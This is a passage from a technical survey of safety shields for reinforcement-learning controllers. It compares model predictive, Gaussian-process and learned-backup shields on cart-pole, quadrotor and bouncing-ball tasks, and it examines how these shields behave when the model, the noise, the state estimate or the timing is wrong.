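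The safety proof is another short induction. Suppose the backup controller can rescue the system from its current state. If the proposed action passes the check, the controller can also rescue the system from the next state. If the action fails the check, the controller takes the first step of the rescue it already had. The system can therefore always be rescued, provided that it starts in the verified set and the simulation is exact.

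The check covers only the system's current state, so it takes at most $N$ simulated steps, whereas a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the check doesn't finish in time, the shield can use the backup controller.

For the cart-pole, Bastani builds the backup controller from two parts. A recovery policy, trained by reinforcement learning, slows a moving cart, and a linear feedback rule holds the pole upright once the cart is nearly at rest. The recovery policy needs no proof because the simulation tests it at every decision. For the feedback rule, which does need a proof, Bastani looks for a function $V$ that never increases under the rule as long as $V \le \epsilon$, so a run that starts in this region stays there. He replaces the sines and cosines in the cart-pole's equations with polynomials to make the search feasible, so the proof strictly covers only an approximation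 of the cart-pole.

In the experiment, the cart had to move right at a speed of 0.1 while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians, or 8.6 degrees, of upright. Bastani trained the policies on runs of 200 steps, used a look-ahead of 100 steps and tested each controller in 100 runs. The unshielded policy was safe in all its 200-step runs and travelled further than the shielded one. The cart made the least progress with a shield that lacked the recovery policy, because the cart could never leave the verified set.

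When Bastani extended the runs from 200 to 1,000 steps without retraining, the unshielded policy's safety rate fell to almost zero, while both shielded versions stayed at 100%. He defines the rate as the share of visited states that are safe, but a policy that was safe for the first 200 of 1,000 steps would score at least 20% by that definition, so the figure probably counts whole runs. In the 200-step test, the shield's only effect was to slow the cart down. The longer test used the same equations as the shield's own simulation, so the 100% rate confirms the program and the proof but doesn't test whether the model is accurate.

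### Planning a better recovery

A backup controller that only knows how to stop can leave a vehicle standing in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss as recovery regret. In a state $s$ where the shield intervenes, it is

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_b(s))$$

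where $V^*(s)$ is the best return achievable from $s$, and $Q^*(s,\pi_b(s))$ is the best return achievable after first taking the backup controller's action.

Their dynamic version keeps the safety check but changes what happens when an action fails it. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

and that passes only through states from which the backup controller could still recover. $R$ is the reward for a step, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $Q$ the learner's own estimate of the return beyond the planned steps. If the planner finds nothing, the shield falls back on the backup controller, so safety doesn't depend on the search. The learner receives a large penalty for the rejected proposal and also learns from the planner's action.

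Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, recovery regret shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Their planner looked five steps ahead, and with a typical discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^5$ is still 0.95. Most of the benefit must therefore come from a good estimate $Q$, which the learner doesn't have at first. Early in training, some of their simulated vehicles got past two rotating gates but failed to reach the goal behind them.

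The researchers tested 13 tasks with five random seeds each. On the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic shield intervened an average of about 21 times per episode, compared with 90 for the original shield. (These averages come from the results for individual tasks. The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1.) In the hardest gate task, for a vehicle that can accelerate in any direction, the average return rose from −0.9 with the original shield to 13.0 with the dynamic one. With a single gate, both scored 11.6, and on the hill-climbing car the original did slightly better, with 85.1 against 81.2.

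The tasks with moving obstacles also reverse the usual trade-off between safety and performance, because the shield improved both. It let the learner approach the goal without its mistakes causing collisions. Three learners without a shield, which only received penalties or cost limits for collisions, had negative average returns in all eight tasks. They had learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles, and most of them still had collisions.

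Planning took about 0.4 s per step in unoptimized code. It would have to be at least four times as fast for a controller that acts ten times a second.

### When the model has to be learned

Both versions of model predictive shielding need exact equations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from recorded steps and predicts the next state as a normal distribution. The distribution is wider where the model has less data.

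The shield predicts what happens if the system takes the proposed action and then follows a linear backup controller, usually for 20 steps. For a limit $\theta_{\max}$ on the pole's angle, every predicted step $k$ must satisfy

$$|\mu_k| + z\,\sigma_k \le \theta_{\max}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the predicted angle, $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation, and $z$ is 3.82 by default. The last prediction must also fit inside the verified set with the same margin. With a limit of 12 degrees, the shield accepts a predicted angle of 8 degrees if the standard deviation is 1 degree, because $8 + 3.82 = 11.82$. It rejects the same angle if the standard deviation is 1.1 degrees. More data narrows the predictions, so the shield becomes more permissive as the model improves.

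Each decision has a permitted risk $\epsilon_t$, and the guarantee for a whole run adds them up:

$$P(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \epsilon_t$$

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step gives at most 2% over 200 steps, hence a guaranteed safety rate of 98% for the cart-pole. (One caption gives the risk per step as 1 in 100,000, but the published cart-pole bound fits 1 in 10,000.)

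This guarantee requires the model's error bars to be right. They were wrong at the start of training, when some violations occurred. It also requires the predictions to be close to normally distributed. Goodall tested this with 5,000 samples per step, and in the obstacle tasks the predictions failed at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. A test with that many samples also detects harmless deviations, so the failures don't show how far the bound is off.

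The third condition, that someone must supply the backup controller and its verified set in advance, is the most restrictive. Goodall computed both for the cart-pole from its known equations, so the shield's designer knew the dynamics even though the learner did not.

Instead of using the formula, one can sample many possible futures and accept the action if all of them are safe. Showing with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 samples per decision, all of them safe. On a cart-pole with a 20-step look-ahead, even 5,000 samples took 36 s, while the formula took 1.7 s, which is still far too slow for a real cart-pole.

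Goodall compared the new shield with both versions of model predictive shielding and with two constrained learning methods, which seek the highest reward while keeping the average cost of violations below a limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each change to the policy so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian penalizes violations and increases the penalty while the cost is too high. The two older shields had an advantage because they ran without noise, since they need an exact model. The constrained learners had a disadvantage because they had neither a model nor a backup controller.

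The table shows average returns over five seeds at the end of training. The percentages are the safety rates of the constrained learners. All three shields had a measured safety rate of 100% in every task.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Original predictive shield | Dynamic version | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
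| Cart-pole, moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Hill-climbing car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (100%) | 32.9 (100%) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (90%) | 33.4 (15%) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Road, one dimension | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
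| Road, two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (97%) | 24.1 (7%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

Safety reduces performance little where the rewarding behavior is already safe. In the first obstacle task, the obstacle lies away from the direct route to the goal, and most methods score about 32. In the second, the obstacle blocks the diagonal from start to goal. PPO-Lagrangian scores 34.2 with a safety rate of zero, presumably by driving straight through, while the original predictive shield makes very little progress.

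On the balancing task, the Gaussian-process method reached the best possible score with less than a tenth of the experience the constrained learners needed. Some of the finished policies were still unsafe without the shield.

### Why the shielded cart hardly moves

The moving cart-pole has the largest performance gap in the table. The learner can earn up to 200 points, one for each step in which the cart reaches a target speed of 0.1. (The paper's appendix bases the points on the cart's position instead.) The shielded learners never dropped the pole, but they earned only 31 to 65 points. CPO earned 152 and failed in 2% of runs, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 171 and failed in 19%.

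CPO had a measured safety rate of 98%, the same rate that Goodall's theorem guarantees for the Gaussian-process shield, and five times the shield's return. An engineer who would accept one fall in 50 runs might reasonably prefer CPO. But its 98% was measured for one set of finished policies on one simulated cart, whereas the shield's 98% is a lower limit for any learned policy, as long as the model and the backup controller meet the theorem's conditions. CPO's figure also doesn't limit falls during training, and Bastani's experiment showed that an unshielded policy can fail completely once the runs get longer.

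A small verified set probably explains much of the loss. The shield accepts an action only if the backup controller can return the system to this set within the look-ahead. With a look-ahead of 20 steps, or 2 s, the braking car can lose at most 4 m/s, so the shield limits it to about 4 m/s even if the nearest wall is a kilometre away. With brakes half as strong, the limit would be 2 m/s. If the designer could prove that the backup controller is safe at all speeds up to 1 m/s, rather than only at a standstill, each limit would rise by 1 m/s.

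A learned model makes this worse, because the whole predicted distribution has to fit inside the verified set. If the standard deviation of the pole's angle is 1 degree, the set must be at least 7.6 degrees wide at that point. A longer look-ahead gives the backup controller more time to return, but the predictions may become less certain.

The backup controller on this cart-pole also works against the task. Goodall designed it to bring the cart to rest at the centre of the track, so every intervention reduces the speed or distance that earns points. Bastani's backup controller interferes less because it stabilizes the pole wherever the cart is. The choice between the two controllers doesn't affect whether the pole stays up.

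The hopping robot, which has one leg, 11 state variables and three motors, is the extreme case. It earns a point for each step in which it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. Goodall's backup controller balances it in a standing position, and the verified set around this position was so small that the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps. The robot therefore stood still and scored 1,000, the joint best among the methods with a perfect safety rate. CPO scored only slightly more, at 1,005, so the test shows very little about how much safety reduces the performance of a robot that can hop.

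The robot's verified set is also uncertain, despite its name. Goodall enlarged it step by step and tested each size with 256 random simulations. Even if all 256 stay inside the set, up to 1.8% of starting states could lead out of it, at 99% confidence.

Goodall concludes that the shield's performance depends heavily on the backup controller and the size of the verified set. For complex systems that make and break contact with the ground, finding a large enough set is still an open problem. A robot in mid-hop can't come to rest before it lands, so a controller designed around standing still covers only a small part of the hopping motion. Goodall suggests that richer or learned backup controllers may be essential for such systems.

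### Masking, replacing or projecting an action

Like the backup controller, the way a shield corrects an action can affect performance. Suppose a motor accepts torques from −2 to 2, but only torques up to 0.5 are safe in the current state, and the learner outputs 1.5.

- Masking removes the unsafe torques beforehand, so the learner chooses between −2 and 0.5.
- Replacement substitutes another safe action, for example the −1 that a backup controller would apply.
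- Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, here 0.5.

For a proposed action $a$ and a set $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ of safe actions, projection solves

$$\min_{\tilde a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \|\tilde a - a\|^2$$

Projection changes the learner's choice as little as possible, but it tends to leave the system at the edge of what is safe, where the next action may need correcting too. Masking is easy with a short list of actions, as in the ball game, and harder with continuous ones, because the set of safe actions can have an awkward shape. Model predictive shielding uses replacement.

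*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2023) compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor stabilization task. Replacement performed best, although it is relatively simple to build. Penalizing the learner each time the shield intervened also improved training. Without the penalty, a learner may keep proposing unsafe actions because the shield corrects them.

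Two stabilization tasks are a narrow basis for a general ranking. A typical backup controller steers towards rest, which is also the goal in both tasks, so replacing the agent's action with the controller's usually helps. On the moving cart-pole, the same replacement takes the cart away from its goal, so projection might well do better.

### Learning the backup controller

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a learned backup policy instead of one supplied by an engineer. One policy learns to maximize reward, and the backup policy learns to minimize the probability of ever violating the safety property. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the limit for that step. As the backup policy improves, the shield can allow more actions.

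The method also handles rules that depend on past events, such as a rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. It adds the relevant history to the state, just as the water tank's shield added the time since the valve last switched.

RECREG has three modes for systems with a manageable number of states. If the transition probabilities are known, the shield meets the safety limit from the first step of training. If the program estimates them from counts, the guarantee applies once the program has tried every action in every state often enough. If the program learns the risk of each action directly, safety is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite training.

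For the second mode, the required number of visits to each pair of state and action grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the look-ahead, $\epsilon'$ the tolerated error in the risk and $\delta$ the probability that the estimates mislead. With 100 states, a look-ahead of 10 steps and a tolerated error of 1%, the first two factors alone come to 100 million visits per pair. Few training runs would come close, so good results in this mode are mostly experimental evidence.

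Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG with ten seeds on a set of small grid worlds and control tasks. It met the required safety probability in almost all of them, and the exceptions were mostly tasks with many states. The other methods met the requirement less reliably, and often earned less reward when they did.

The known-probability mode also earned more reward than ProbShield, a method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. On a grid with bombs, RECREG earned 26.3 and ProbShield 19.0, and RECREG earned more on the other three tasks as well. ProbShield provably preserves the best permitted reward, but training doesn't find the policy that earns it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the gap to the number of choices ProbShield requires, since its learner has to assign a risk budget to every possible next state.

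In a separate experiment, Goodall and Belardinelli applied the idea to Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The program plays from screen images and estimates risk with DreamerV3, a neural network that learns to predict how the game continues. Over five seeds, RECREG earned more reward than two other safe-learning methods based on the same network and kept the violation rate low. The tabular guarantees carry over only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, and nobody proved that they were. One of the two safety rules was close to ordinary good play, so even an unconstrained learner seldom broke it.

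### How stable the rankings are

Two of these studies report results for tasks with the same names, so they give a rough test of how repeatable the scores are. The average returns for the two predictive shields agree to within 0.3, probably because Goodall reused the earlier settings. The constrained learners' scores differ widely between the studies. On the hill-climbing car, PPO-Lagrangian scored −21.3 in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues and 73.2 in Goodall's, while CPO scored 9.6 and −30.4 respectively.

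On the one-dimensional road, PPO-Lagrangian never broke the speed limit in the earlier study but broke it in every run in the later one, with almost the same return. One likely reason is that Goodall's version adds random changes in speed of up to a tenth of the limit at every step. This noise makes a policy that drives exactly at the limit, which would otherwise be safe, almost certain to exceed it. The shielded vehicles kept a margin below the limit and earned just as much, so the failures on this task reflect how the constrained learner was set up more than any real conflict between speed and safety.

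The order among the shields is uncertain for a different reason, which is that their returns are often too close to separate. Goodall counts seven of ten tasks in which the Gaussian-process shield had the highest return of all methods with perfect safety. Two of these are ties, and in four others (the hill-climbing car and three obstacle tasks) its lead over the next-best shield is smaller than the standard error of the difference. In the seventh, the one-dimensional road, its lead is less than 1%. Even on the moving cart-pole, the dynamic version's 65 points and the Gaussian-process shield's 31 are only 1.4 standard errors apart. The gap between the Gaussian-process shield and either constrained learner on that task is clearer, at more than three standard errors.

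With five seeds, a single run can determine the result of a comparison. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the original predictive shield averaged 8.6 on the first obstacle task with a standard deviation of 47.9, while the dynamic version averaged 32.7. Four runs at 32.6 and one at −87 would give almost the same mean and standard deviation as the original shield's. If that is what happened, the two shields performed about equally well in four of the five runs, and the original's lower average is mainly due to one bad run. More seeds would settle such comparisons, but each of Goodall's runs took between several hours and a day.

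## Tests in which the model is wrong

Most of the shields described so far were tested on the same equations used to build them. Researchers can also build a controller for one system and test it on a slightly different one. The noise may be larger than the model allows, the controller may have a wrong estimate of the state, or the equations may leave out or misstate some of the physics.

### A ball that bounces less than expected

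In the bouncing ball environment, a guarantee can depend heavily on one assumed number. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the rules that Brorholt and colleagues set for the ball, not published or experimental results.

The best moment to hit the ball is when it rises past 4 m, because a hit has no effect below that height and the ball slows down above it. If the ball is on its way to a peak of $H$ metres, its speed at 4 m is

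$$v = \sqrt{2g(H-4)}$$

with $g = 9.81$. The weakest possible hit sends it down at $0.9v+4$. If the ball then keeps a share $r$ of its speed in the bounce, the next peak is

$$H' = r^2\left(4 + \frac{(0.9v+4)^2}{2g}\right)$$

A rising ball that would peak at 6 m passes 4 m at 6.3 m/s, and the hit sends it down at 9.6 m/s. With $r = 0.85$, the lowest value in the model, the next peak is 6.3 m, so the ball gains height. With $r = 0.80$, the next peak is 5.6 m, so it loses height. If $r$ stays at 0.80, the following peaks are 5.2, 4.9, 4.5, 4.1 and 3.4 m, and the ball is out of reach after six bounces, or a little over six seconds. Starting the ball higher delays this but does not prevent it.

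Setting $H' = H$ gives the value of $r$ at which a peak just sustains itself:

$$r^2 = \frac{8g + v^2}{8g + (0.9v+4)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest for a peak of about 5.6 m, where $r = 0.828$. But the player acts only every 0.1 s, so by the time it acts, the ball may have been above 4 m for almost that long and slowed by 1 m/s. The table gives the lowest $r$ at which the player can keep the ball bouncing if every bounce is equally weak.

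| | Hit exactly at 4 m | Hit 0.1 s late | Hit 0.2 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest hits | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Strongest hits | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.829 |

At $r = 0.80$ the ball keeps bouncing only if every hit is almost full strength and almost exactly on time. A worst-case shield must allow for the weakest hits and the latest timing, so it needs an $r$ of at least 0.841. The model's limit of 0.85 is only 0.009 above that. A designer who chose a more cautious limit of 0.84 would have found no safe states.

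Two cases outside the proof show that the ball can recover from some weak bounces but not others. From a peak of 6 m, one bounce at 0.80 still leaves the ball high enough for later bounces at 0.85 to lift it again, even if every hit is 0.1 s late. From 5 m, the same bounce and a late hit leave a peak of about 4.5 m, and the ball then keeps losing height with further late, weak hits and bounces at 0.85.

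### Disturbing a cart-pole and a quadrotor

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a free test suite for experiments of this kind. It simulates a cart-pole, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path. The user can vary the starting state, the masses, the pole's length and the quadrotor's moment of inertia. The suite can also disturb the motor commands and the controller's measurements, or apply outside forces such as wind. A disturbance of commands or measurements can be white noise (a new random value at each step), a sudden offset that stays, or a short impulse.

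In one comparison, two controllers started with a model whose parameters were "overestimated by 150%", which probably means 1.5 times the true values. One was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a fixed feedback rule computed from the model. The other, GP-MPC, plans ahead and corrects its model with a Gaussian process as it collects data. After learning, GP-MPC balanced the cart-pole almost exactly as an LQR with the true parameters did. PPO and SAC, two standard learning methods that use no model, needed about 1,000 s of simulated experience to perform as well as GP-MPC did with the uncorrected model.

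The wrong model also helped controllers learn to stay within safety limits on the cart-pole. GP-MPC and a safety filter that learned to correct the same model needed much less data than PPO with a learned safety layer to reduce violations. After training, all three rarely violated the limits, and their violation rates were about the same.

Robustness to one disturbance did not carry over to another. RAP, which trains against a group of simulated opponents, coped well with noise in the motor commands, the disturbance it had trained on, but less well with a changed pole length. PPO trained on poles of random length handled a changed length better than ordinary PPO. Yuan and colleagues present these results mainly to demonstrate the suite and warn that such comparisons depend on careful tuning.

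In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) used the suite for a larger comparison. She trained PPO, SAC, RAP and RAP's predecessor RARL, which has a single opponent, to balance the cart-pole without added disturbances. She then tested each in 25 runs of up to 250 steps at increasing levels of disturbance.

White noise lowered all four scores gradually and by similar amounts. A lasting offset had a more sudden effect. PPO's score fell little until a constant push on the cart exceeded 5 N, whereas SAC failed in one run at 4.5 N. PPO was the most robust overall, although RARL and RAP were designed for robustness.

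Measurement errors mattered only if they lasted. Very large errors over two steps had no visible effect, but an error that rose and fell throughout the run soon made all four controllers fail. The scores can be misleading here. Glossop divides each run's return by its length, so a controller that drops the pole early can score higher than one that keeps it up for longer, as SAC sometimes did.

PPO and RAP usually performed best when they had trained without white noise, even if the test was noisy. Noise in the measurements during training reduced their scores almost to zero. An extra million training steps made PPO worse.

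Glossop also tried PPO with a safety layer, the closest thing to a shield in her study. It performed poorly even without disturbances, because the layer could enforce only one limit at a time and the task limited both the pole's angle and the cart's position. She left it out of the later tests and did not measure safety violations, so her results are about the learners that a shield would supervise.

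### Noise larger than assumed

A designer can prepare for larger noise by widening the bound before computing the shield. For the ball, the bound can be widened by almost nothing. Other systems may allow more widening, but a wider bound makes the shield more cautious, as with truncated Gaussian noise.

*Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) criticises an earlier safety filter for this conservatism and instead estimates the disturbance during operation from the difference between the system's actual motion and the motion the model predicts. The filter then has to guard only against disturbances close to the estimate.

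The designer still has to know how far off the estimate can be. The error bound in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) requires a limit, set in advance, on how fast the disturbance can change. If the wind's force changes by at most 2 N per second and the estimate lags by a quarter of a second, the error is at most about 0.5 N. A gust that builds at 20 N per second would raise the error to 5 N, and the filter's guarantee would no longer hold.

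An estimator of this kind can learn that a ball has permanently lost some of its bounce, but it can't predict the next bounce if each one is random. The estimator in the 2025 paper also assumes that the controller receives the exact state, so it handles unknown forces only if the measurements are good.

A shield without an estimator can also tolerate some disturbances outside its model. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it. Their shield uses a simplified model to predict the angle at the end of that interval. If the predicted angle is too large, the shield applies an LQR's action for the shortest permitted interval.

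The researchers applied constant, periodic and brief forces to a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor. The shield intervened more often as the forces grew, and every episode ended safely. However, control updates became more frequent, and the method was meant to reduce them. The quadrotor test was easy because the forces affected the quadrotor's height, while the shield monitored only its tilt.

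### Wrong or missing physics

The quadrotor that moves only up and down has the simplest equation in safe-control-gym:

$$z'' = \frac{T}{m} - g$$

where $z$ is the height, $T$ the thrust and $m$ the mass. A controller built for mass $m$ hovers with a thrust of $mg$. If the real mass is 30% higher, this thrust lets the quadrotor accelerate downward at 2.3 m/s², and it falls 1.1 m in the first second. Feedback can correct the fall, but a shield that still uses the old mass overestimates how quickly the quadrotor can stop falling.

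Haroon and colleagues tested their shields with masses of 0.7 and 1.3 times the assumed value. The lighter pendulum moves faster than its shield predicts, and the shield overrode the policy in 30% of decisions. The average time between updates fell from 0.40 to 0.25 s. Overrides were few in episodes where the pendulum started nearly upright and many where it started further away. On the lighter cart-pole, the shield overrode 14% of decisions. The quadrotor's results hardly changed, probably because its shield had a margin of 9 degrees, compared with 1.9 degrees for the pendulum.

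The light pendulum stayed stable in all 100 test episodes. This is statistical evidence and not a guarantee, because the proof uses the original mass. At 99% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.5%.

Training on varied masses removed most of the overrides. With masses drawn between 0.6 and 1.4 times the assumed value, the share of overrides at 0.7 times the assumed mass fell from 30% to zero on the pendulum and from 14% to 0.16% on the cart-pole, with almost no loss of performance at the original mass. This contrasts with Glossop's results for white noise, possibly because the mass stays the same during an episode, so the policy can learn timing that works for the whole range, whereas each new noise value is unpredictable. Both test masses were within the training range, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would handle a mass outside it.

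On a more complex quadrotor with 12 state variables, the shield never intervened, even with the mass changed by 30%, so the test is better evidence about the policy than about the shield. The proof fails for this quadrotor, as Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, because its backup controller is unstable when it updates only every 0.04 s. In the simplified model, a deviation in the worst direction grows by about 19% per update, or almost sixfold in ten updates. The shield could therefore have made matters worse if it had needed to take over for long.

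An adaptive shield can instead estimate the changed physics during operation. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) combines a learned model of the hidden physics with a margin for the model's prediction errors. In simulation, this method consistently had fewer safety violations than other methods, including in conditions outside the training range, and added only modest computing time. It requires a dataset recorded in advance, and its theory bounds the average rate of violations but does not rule them out.

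In their 2026 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues used a shield that estimates transition probabilities during training. In most environments, violations were about as frequent as with a shield built on the true probabilities. However, some updates to the shield temporarily lowered the learner's performance because they changed which actions it could take. The first update usually changed the most.

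No amount of data corrects for an effect that the model cannot represent. Suppose a shield estimates the bounce but its model leaves out air resistance. If the air takes 3% of the ball's speed between bounces, a bounce of 0.85 has roughly the same effect as one of 0.82, which is below every threshold for the weakest hits. The designer could account for the loss by lowering the bound on the bounce, but the bound for this ball cannot go any lower.

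A safety filter can also remove some of the original controller's protection against a wrong model. Engineers design aircraft controllers with robustness margins, which measure how far the aircraft may differ from the model before the controller becomes unstable. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a standard filter kept a simulated aircraft's pitch rate within limits that the original controller exceeded. But the original margins no longer apply while the filter is changing commands. The paper proposes a filter that accounts for the behaviour of the whole control loop.

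### A wrong estimate of the state

Even with correct equations, a shield can apply the right rule to the wrong state, as in the case of the misread water gauge. Many recent studies of this problem use a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), the basic filter permits an action only if

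$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)$$

for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\lambda = 0.1$, a vehicle may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance per step, so it never reaches the wall. If its sensor overstates the distance, however, it can still hit the wall.

The remedy for the tank was to add a margin for sensor error, but large errors are hard to cover this way. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) compares several ways to build such a margin. A filter with a strong guarantee may not exist once the error gets large. Filters with a fixed margin are always available but can allow violations. Filters that adjust the margin may guarantee only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. A filter that requires an action to be safe in every state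 the vehicle might be in can keep it unnecessarily far from obstacles.

A margin also depends on the estimator's reported error being correct. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee that assumes this. Suppose a vehicle's estimated position is three reported standard deviations from an obstacle, and the errors are normally distributed. If the reported standard deviation is correct, the chance that the vehicle is actually past the obstacle's edge is 0.13%. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, the margin is only 1.5 true standard deviations, and the chance rises to 6.7%.

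A better model of measurement error can reduce the performance lost to the safety margin. A camera, for example, may be accurate in some places and poor in others. In the simulations of *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025), the controller was less cautious and tracked more accurately when its error model varied with the state than when it assumed fixed noise.

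*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) studies shields for controllers that rely on a neural network for perception. The shield tracks the probability that the agent is in each state. It uses labelled data to estimate how often the network confuses one state with another, and puts a confidence interval around each error rate, as the robust shields did for transition probabilities.

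In their example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 40 and 60%, and otherwise in state 2. The network then gives a reading that occurs in 70 to 90% of cases in state 1 and in 20 to 40% of cases in state 2. The lowest probability of state 1 that fits this information is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 54\%$$

and the highest is 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires 50% certainty allows it, and one that requires 60% blocks it.

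Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with one that uses only the best estimate of each error rate. In one test, an aircraft follows the centre line of a runway using camera images. In another, a robot avoids obstacles on a grid with 50 states but only three possible readings. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows results from 200 runs per shield, at the setting with the fewest failures.

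| Test | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | best estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Aircraft | range of estimates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle grid | best estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle grid | range of estimates | 6% | 80% | 14% |

On the grid, the more robust shield prevented ten failures per hundred runs but left 28 more runs stuck. Being stuck may be acceptable for an aircraft on the ground, which can stop and wait, but a quadrotor in the air or a player with a falling ball cannot. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) can also leave the agent stuck, in exchange for a global safety guarantee.

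The formal guarantee for the range-based shield is weak over many steps. If each action is safe with at least 95% probability, the lower bound on the probability that the aircraft stays safe for all 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The bound also assumes that the true error rates lie within the intervals, which could be false if the camera performs worse in fog than in the labelled data.

On the cart-pole, all the shields did about equally well at their best settings, with roughly 97 to 99% of runs safe and none stuck. The readings almost identified the state, so extra caution made little difference. This version is also very coarse, dividing each variable into only three intervals. Each interval for the pole's angle covers about 10 degrees, while the pole fails at 12 degrees. The guarantee applies to this 82-state model, not to a continuously moving pole.

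### Old measurements

A delay produces a wrong state estimate even if the sensor is perfect. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) defines an observation delay of $\tau_o$ to mean that the controller at time $t$ receives the state from time $t - \tau_o$. For the ball, a delay of 0.1 s can make a hit 0.2 s late if the player treats the old reading as current. The lowest workable $r$ then rises to 0.854, just above the model's limit of 0.85, so the worst-case safe set disappears.

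A player who knows the delay can avoid this by predicting the present state. After a bounce, the ball takes several tenths of a second to climb to 4 m, so the player receives a reading of its new speed before it gets there. The player can then calculate the ball's current height and velocity exactly from the equations of free fall. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) formally defines the information available to such a player as the older observations plus all the actions the player has taken since.

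A delay between the command and the motor is harder to correct, because the filter can't change commands that are already on their way. For a car at 5 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s adds a metre to the stopping distance. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) therefore requires the system to stay safe without the filter's help during the initial delay. After that, the filter works with a predicted state. If prediction errors or other disturbances are too large, it guarantees only that the system stays near the safe set.

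If the delay varies, a designer can make every action wait for the longest possible delay. This makes the timing predictable but slows every response. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) calls this overly conservative, since most delays may be short. Its method postpones the final choice of action until the actual delay is known. That can improve performance, but a worst-case shield would still have to allow for the longest delay.

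## What the benchmark suites include and leave out

Most researchers take their test systems from a benchmark suite, a published collection of simulated environments with a common programming interface, instead of building a new one for every paper. The designers of a few suites therefore decide which difficulties most new safety methods are tested on. One such suite, safe-control-gym, includes a cart-pole and quadrotors. The other suites differ from it a good deal.

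*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides simulated robots that drive, run and push boxes among obstacles. It runs on MuJoCo, which simulates bodies in contact. *MASA Safe RL Docs* (Goodall, Adalat and colleagues, 2025) describes MASA-Safe-RL, a library at a "very early stage" that consists mostly of grid worlds and mazes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces MiniGridSafe, which adds hazards to a popular library of grid worlds. Google's realworldrl-suite, which Yuan and colleagues compare with their own suite, tests robustness by disturbing standard robot tasks.

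The table shows what each suite contains. Hidden state means information that affects what happens next but does not reach the controller.

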